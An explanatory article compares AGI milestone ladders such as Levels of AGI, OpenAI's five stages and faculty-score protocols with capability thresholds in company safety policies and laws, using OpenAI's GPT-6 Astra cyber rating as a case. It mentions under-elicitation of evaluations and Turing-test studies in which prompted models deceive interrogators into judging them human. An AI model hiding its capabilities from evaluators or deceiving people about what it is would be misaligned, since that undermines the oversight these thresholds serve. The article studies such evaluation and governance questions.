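# AGI milestone ladders and AI safety thresholds: designing a scale to describe progress and a scale to trigger safeguards

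## What ladders and triggers are, and who uses them

AGI milestone ladders and AI safety thresholds are two kinds of scale for judging what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A milestone ladder describes progress by sorting systems into ordered levels, usually with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board, near the top. A safety threshold marks a capability that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. When a system reaches the threshold, the developer must take specified precautions. Both kinds of scale come as a short series of named steps, which makes them easy to confuse.

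OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra raised both questions within a month. The company released it on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Information Age, which reported that remark, also reported dissenting views. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was sure testers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Astra had almost solved ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which saw meaningful progress but did not claim the model was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,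 had recently said that declaring AGI would have no significance.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it monitored every use in which the model acted on its own, including training.

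In further testing, Astra found flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to be placed there. OpenAI still released Astra two days later, because the threshold requires safeguards but does not ban release. It judged that its protections had reduced the risk enough, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

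OpenAI therefore acted for 25 days while the question was still unsettled. The argument over AGI, by contrast, can go on for years because no safeguard depends on the outcome.

### Terms

A *ladder* is an ordered set of levels that describes how capable AI systems are in general, with no action attached to any level. "AGI" by itself is a ladder with one level. A *trigger* is a capability threshold that requires someone to act, usually by adding safeguards, once a model reaches it or the developer cannot rule out that it has. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, access limits, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy).

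Triggers usually concern one domain at a time. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, but that rating doesn't cover its biology capabilities or its general intelligence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The domains that came up most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

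Both scales depend on *evaluations*, which are tests or studies meant to show what a model can do. An evaluation may be a fixed set of questions, an attempt by experts to get the model to break into a system, or a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The same model can do much better with tools and several attempts than when a tester simply asks it once. *Under-elicitation* occurs when a model scores below what it could reach with more of this effort. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in October 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation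 was low. On a ladder, under-elicitation makes the recorded date of a milestone a little late, but on a trigger it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

### What each scale must do

People mostly use ladders to look back. Brockman told reporters that AGI had arrived "in bits and pieces" rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). If progress comes that way, nobody can expect to identify the day a level is reached as it happens, and little is lost by waiting to judge. Each level needs a description that people will mostly agree on and can later check against what systems did.

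A ladder must also be easy to communicate. OpenAI's five-level scale, as described in TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale*, put chatbots such as ChatGPT at Level 1. Level 2 was a system that could match a person with a PhD at basic problem solving. Descriptions this simple are easy to repeat, but they are vague. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, responded to another OpenAI phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", by asking in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

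Ladders are probably worst at staying comparable over time. OpenAI has defined AGI both as systems generally smarter than humans and as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet the second definition but not the first, so two announcements of AGI may not refer to the same thing. Comparison also becomes harder when a model gets full marks on a test, because the test cannot show how much better the next model is. OpenAI reported on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks.

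A trigger has to fire early because safeguards take time to build and some of the danger comes before release. Someone may steal the weights, or the model may do damage during training or testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the lower danger level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher level, Critical, also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In a post that it later updated, Google DeepMind (2025) described "early-warning evaluations" and wrote that it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold.

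A trigger must also work when the measurements are bad, as they often are. It can fire when the dangerous capability is absent (a *false alarm*) or fail to fire when the capability is present (a *missed crossing*). A single test score may not settle whether a model has the capability. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Biological risk is even harder to measure. In a post explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Yet passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long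 that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

A trigger that required proof would not fire in such a case. The phrase "cannot rule out" is one remedy, because it makes doubt alone enough to require action. Anthropic took a similar approach when it added safeguards as a precaution without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. Such caution can inconvenience ordinary users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

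Finally, a trigger has to name the required action, or it only marks a level. If a company agrees that a model is dangerous but has not decided what to do about it, it will have that argument while a finished product is waiting for release. The action also has to be one the company will actually take, which has proved difficult.

### The main documents

The best-known ladder, from the 2023 Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI*, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Discussion of triggers focuses mostly on three company policies.

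- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the protections that go with them. Anthropic calls a set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), a term that until October 2024 also covered classes of models. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, lists it as current.
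- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and now in its second version, from April 2025, sets the High and Critical thresholds in each domain of risk that the company tracks.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework rests on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.

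Nine other companies have published frameworks: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR counted twelve companies in total in December 2025, and Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI gave the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026.

Not every published framework contains a trigger. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, so at least two companies have thresholds but no stated plan to avoid underestimating their models. One of these is xAI, which has particular reason to care whether its scores are too low because it relies more than most on quantitative benchmarks.

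### From if-then commitments to law

METR introduced triggers of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy built on them that September. The policy makes "if-then" commitments, in which the company adopts stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Anthropic said the worst risks did not yet exist but might appear quickly. Conditional commitments let it prepare for those risks without heavily restricting the weak models it had at the time.

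Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, that the copies would become industry standards or inform laws, and that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. The first hope largely came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

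Lawmakers then adopted the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the think tank American Enterprise Institute.

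The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about how to design thresholds. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached. The California law's passage on thresholds doesn't require a tier that the model has yet to reach.

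These laws make published frameworks binding to a degree, but largely let each company set its own thresholds. As deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. The companies have also begun to separate legal compliance from their own policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to address the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

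In February 2026 Anthropic, which wrote the first if-then policy, dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It kept its existing protections but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that a developer who stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund report a second justification, which matters for designing triggers. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced very burdensome measures or even a pause.

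## Writing levels that outsiders can recognize

Reaching a level on a ladder obliges nobody to act, so a ladder's author can freely choose what to measure. But the ladder is of little use unless people outside the author's organization can agree on a system's level. To make that possible, the author must decide what to measure, which humans to compare the system with, which tasks to count, and how well the system must do to pass. Each published ladder specifies some of these and leaves others open.

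### What to measure

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) examines nine earlier accounts of AGI or similar concepts and draws six principles from their strengths and weaknesses.

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", for example, is a computer that really has a mind, and scientists have no agreed way to detect one.
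2. It should cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the best language models of 2023 already were AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model also has to be reliably right.
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A system can therefore be AGI without a robot body.
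4. It should concern potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it out of that job.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score automatically.
6. It should describe a path with several levels, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars, and not a single endpoint.

The fourth principle weighs against measuring AGI by money, even though money is easy to count. Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could make $1 million from $100,000 within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

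The fifth principle makes it harder for judges to agree. Morris and colleagues expect the most lifelike tasks to be open-ended and sometimes to need a qualitative verdict, which leaves more room for disagreement than a multiple-choice score does.

OpenAI now favors perplexity, a measure that requires no verdicts. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to track progress with it and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Two laboratories that run the same model on the same text should get the same number, and they don't need a list of tasks. But nobody can recognize a perplexity of 10 by using a model.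 The number also has no human reference point, even though Altman and Brockman want to use it to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues' ladder has six levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general version. The examples below are theirs and date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
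| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
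| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median among people who are literate and fluent in English, a much higher standard than the median of the world's population.

A narrow system has to reach the standard on one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general system has to reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The general rating is a minimum, so a Competent AGI may be Expert or Superhuman at some tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best language models Emerging AGI because they judged the models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. They recommended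 that developers publish a model's full mix of levels in its documentation.

The table also helps clarify what other people mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues place the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work fits Exceptional AGI better, and many other definitions fit Competent AGI. Two people who agree completely about a system's abilities can disagree about whether it is AGI because their definitions are three levels apart.

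Morris and colleagues put the freedom that people give a system on a separate scale of autonomy, which has six levels:

- At Level 0 a person works without AI.
- At Level 1 the AI is a tool for small parts of a task that a person fully controls, such as checking the grammar of a draft.
- At Level 2 it is a consultant, with a substantial role but only when someone calls on it, for instance to summarize documents.
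- At Level 3 it is a collaborator on equal terms with a person.
- At Level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
- At Level 5 it is an agent that works entirely on its own.

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. They listed two risks of full autonomy, concentration of power and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims people did not intend. Separate scales for capability and autonomy are useful in practice because a model's capability level stays the same when a customer switches from asking it questions to letting it run unattended.

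### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up a simpler ladder, which it shared with its staff in July 2024. An OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced gives the five levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024):

1. Chatbots, AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents, systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators, AI that can aid in invention.
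5. Organizations, AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff at the time that the company's systems were at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. Quartz also reported that the standard for Level 2 is a person with a doctorate and no access to tools, and that a Level 3 system can act for its user for several days.

Each of the five levels describes something different that a product does, so the scale doesn't measure a single quantity. Level 1 concerns conversation, Level 2 problem solving, Level 3 action over time, Level 4 a kind of result, and Level 5 the output of a whole institution. Systems might not reach the levels in order. A system might run errands for days while solving problems worse than someone with a doctorate, and the scale has no rule for deciding whether that system is at Level 3 or still at Level 1.

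The levels are also loosely worded. One describes AI that can "aid in invention," which a good chemistry database can do. Axios noted that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI itself. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, since none of the five levels has that name. The top level has no human comparison, because no single person can do the work of an organization.

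### Scores for ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced levels with a percentage. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The theory underlies almost all the major individual intelligence tests. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

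| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals more than doubled in two years, but scores for individual abilities stayed uneven. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. To earn points for storage, a model must, for example, summarize the ending of a draft novel that a user showed it the day before. These scores do not cover Astra or the other 2026 models.

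Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Without a fixed dataset, it is harder for a company to raise its score by training on the test questions, but two graders who accept the same definition can still disagree about the grading and publish different totals.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that disagreement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper. They found that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but the two lists differ. Eight of Burnell and colleagues' faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text,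 speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list and recommend measuring it separately, partly because it depends on hardware and networks.

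Their protocol has three stages.

1. Evaluators test the system on a broad suite of tasks that isolate each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. The tasks vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. They give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.
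3. For each faculty they calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before concluding anything from that, since no sample contains the full range of human ability. They also ask evaluators to report how uncertain each score is, because a generative model may give very different answers to the same question on different tries, and a test meant for one faculty may partly measure another.

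The protocol was a plan when Burnell and colleagues published it. Good tests existed for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but the researchers found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them.

### What two judges would have to settle

Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think fits most existing definitions of AGI, requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. Two careful judges could test the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies, because "adult", "tasks" and "most" each have several reasonable readings.

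#### Which adults

A percentile threshold can be much harder or easier to meet depending on which people the system is compared with. If a fraction *s* of adults have some skill, and all of them outscore everyone who lacks it, then a system at percentile *p* among the skilled outscores a fraction 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults. For example, if one adult in ten has the skill, a system at the median of skilled adults outscores 95% of all adults, while a system at the median of all adults may not have the skill at all.

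Google DeepMind researchers have used both kinds of baseline. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, propose comparing it with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They wanted a broad sample that still had the knowledge people usually gain through schooling. Each baseline suits different tasks. A broad sample makes sense for basic faculties such as memory and attention, which nearly every adult has, but for translation or tax law it would mostly show that people have never learned the skill.

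Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" falls somewhere between the two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates definitions of AGI by how well they can settle disputes, gives their definition a high mark for naming its reference group precisely. The mark seems generous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree, and many graduates would presumably fall short.

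Another difficulty is that a typical adult does not reach the median on every task, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is much larger. It is still below half, so a system that scores above the median on all ten does something most people could not.

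#### Which tasks, and how many are "most"

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this part is unfinished. They do not list the tasks, set the share of them that a system must pass, or decide whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They do not propose a test, and they want any future test to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

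The share of tasks a system passes also depends on how finely a judge divides them. A judge can count mathematics as one task, or as five by separating arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Counting it as five raises the share for a system that is good at mathematics and poor at music.

The pass mark matters just as much. GPT-5's scores illustrate this, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. GPT-5 passes two of the ten abilities if passing requires full marks, five if it requires more than half marks, and eight if it requires four marks or more.

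In ordinary English, "most" can mean 51%, but Morris and colleagues seem to mean something much stricter. They expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since individual people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent. They mention 90% only as an example of a rule they hesitate to set. A system that passed 70% of the tasks would therefore be Competent AGI under the plain meaning of the table, but probably not as they intend it. They also write that showing a system is not an AGI at some level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read strictly, that would let a critic reject a system over a handful of failures, however many tasks it had passed.

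#### Under what conditions

Judges also have to agree on what help a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues regard internet search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the tools from the model. They acknowledge that a system that looks up a historical event has demonstrated search rather than memory. The two approaches could give the same product very different memory scores.

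Comparing a system with people also raises the question of which tools the people may use. Burnell and colleagues would give the human sample the same tools as the system. OpenAI's Level 2 uses a person with a doctorate but no tools as the comparison. Morris and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest that it may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they say, it makes sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is how people now drive.

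A system's rating can also depend on how much effort testers put into bringing out its ability. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for what it could produce, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts good enough to get its best work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar gap in the well-educated-adult definition, which leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting counts.

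A version of the level that two judges could apply might read as follows. The system attempts a private set of 500 tasks, drawn in equal numbers from ten published categories. It scores at or above the median of adults who have practiced the skill on at least 90% of all the tasks and at least 70% of the tasks in each category. The people and the system have the same tools and time limit, and the system gets one attempt at each task. The numbers are illustrative, and other choices would be just as defensible, but someone needs to make them before the test, because afterwards each side will know which choice favors it.

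### A name people can repeat, or an accurate profile

A newspaper would print "Competent AGI" without that full definition, and readers would supply their own meaning. Axios reported that Brockman closed the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and the phrase spread without needing a test to support it.

Even specialists make mistakes when they summarize a ladder. In a primer for general readers, METR correctly reported that Levels of AGI placed systems such as ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI". But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says the framework places current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. The mistake is understandable, because Morris and colleagues did list language models as Competent at a few narrow tasks, and many people would not consider a system at the level of an unskilled human to be AGI. Axios wrote in 2024 that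 neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google's mention autonomy, overlooking both Google's separate autonomy scale and OpenAI's third level, which is about systems that take actions.

More precise definitions do not solve this problem. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. To reach Level 1, a system must, among other things, use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions shift mildly. Level 2 requires its capability to keep growing as it uses more resources, for at least seven days in a row. Judges with the same records could probably agree on whether a system had met these conditions. But Level 3 is called "Baby AGI", and most people would remember only the name.

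A single percentage is easier to repeat than a full profile, but its simplicity can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so a high average cannot make up for a severe gap.

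It is probably better to publish a short name and a profile together, with a rule fixed in advance for deriving the name from the profile. Morris and colleagues offer names that people can repeat, but no agreed test for when each applies. Burnell and colleagues offer a test procedure but don't say which profiles would count as AGI. The rule for one named level could be "above the human median on all ten faculties", which is short enough to quote. Anyone who doubted the label could look up the ten scores and find the weakest one. The name should avoid the term AGI, which already has too many meanings for a new rule to replace.

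## Deciding that a level has been reached

Even when a ladder has a clear rule for each level, someone has to collect the scores, decide how far to trust them and announce the result. If the ladder's author doesn't say who, the job falls to whoever announces a result first, who may well be an executive of the company that built the system. It is better to publish the levels with a procedure that covers how to gather evidence, who judges it, how long they wait and what they do when they disagree.

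### Why a ladder can wait

Deciding late that a system has reached a level on a milestone ladder does little harm, because the judges can backdate the decision. If a panel concludes in 2028 that a system released in September 2026 had reached Competent AGI, it can record the date as September 2026, and the record will be as accurate as if the panel had decided on release day. But when a late decision triggers safeguards, they can't prevent harm that has already happened.

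Waiting also makes the verdict more reliable. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios noted that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. OpenAI's demonstration video, in which Astra formatted a contract and booked a tennis court, was not enough to judge that. A year of ordinary use would provide better evidence and give testers time to look for failures and check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

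Agreement that a level has been reached usually comes after the fact. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares Astra to the first smartphone, which lacked many features of today's phones but still began the smartphone era. A buyer at the time could not have known that an era had begun, because that depended on what came next.

### A Turing test that models passed

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, both of whom try to seem human, and must say which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from the person. The game amounts to a ladder with one level, and for 75 years no machine reached it under the original rules.

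In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2026) report that three language models have passed the test. They did the work at UC San Diego, announced their first results in March 2025 and published the full study in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from an online research platform. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. A round lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed 1,023 rounds.

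Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the basic version, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some context, such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

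| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human in almost three games out of four. Jones and Bergen do not think the persona invalidates the result, because every AI system needs some instructions.

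The choice of judges affected the results. LLaMa's rate with the persona was about 20 points lower among undergraduates than among online participants, perhaps because students could ask each other about campus life. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted who would guess correctly, although the researchers did not specifically recruit experts.

The pass mark mattered too. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule makes passing easier in small studies, because small samples rarely produce significant differences. GPT-4.5 with basic instructions won 32 of its 76 games against online participants. That was not significantly below 50%, but by a rough calculation the true rate could be from 31% to 53%. ELIZA's poor results show that interrogators could detect a bad imitation, but not that they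 could detect a slightly flawed one. A ladder should put the burden of proof on the system, for instance by requiring the whole plausible range to lie above 45%. Under that rule, GPT-4.5 with the persona would pass easily in both groups. LLaMa with the persona would pass with the online participants but fail with the undergraduates, where its range is about 36% to 55%.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 more online participants and 15-minute conversations. Interrogators picked LLaMa 56% of the time and ELIZA 17%. The researchers could not retest GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they used GPT-5, which scored 59%. A panel that postpones its tests along with its verdict may find that the system is no longer available. It also cannot recruit judges with the expectations people had in 2025, because people's expectations of machines change as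 they use them. It is safer to collect evidence at release, keep the transcripts, and postpone only the decision.

The result did not settle whether machines are intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test* objected to claiming that AI had passed under these conditions. Turing's level had been public for decades, and a careful experiment showed that models had reached it, but by then many people no longer thought it meant what he had hoped.

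### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen, argued in a *Nature* comment that current AI already has human-level intelligence. Their main argument is that fairness requires us to judge machines as we judge other people, whom we credit with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No person knows everything or can do every mental task, so they think a machine needn't either. They also think it doesn't have to reason as humans do or surpass them.

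Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctorate-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the lower two tiers and that this was enough. They concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary," in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but say people can recognize clear cases without one.

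In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are weak evidence of this because companies may train on the tests or on similar material. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, so anyone comparing only the ratings would have missed that people tended to hold back where evidence was thin, while models gave confident answers.

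Quattrociocchi and colleagues add a list of things that models then did badly, such as keeping goals over time and working through long tasks without human help. Such a list needs checking against every new model release. They also discounted AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as fast recombination of known techniques. AI's later results in mathematics have made that judgment out of date.

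The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a different objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. A gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message could carry on any typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that it isn't biased to accept answers as a sign of intelligence in a human while doubting the same answers from a computer. This is a good argument about the word "intelligence", but it matters less for a ladder such as Levels of AGI, whose criteria deliberately exclude how systems work.

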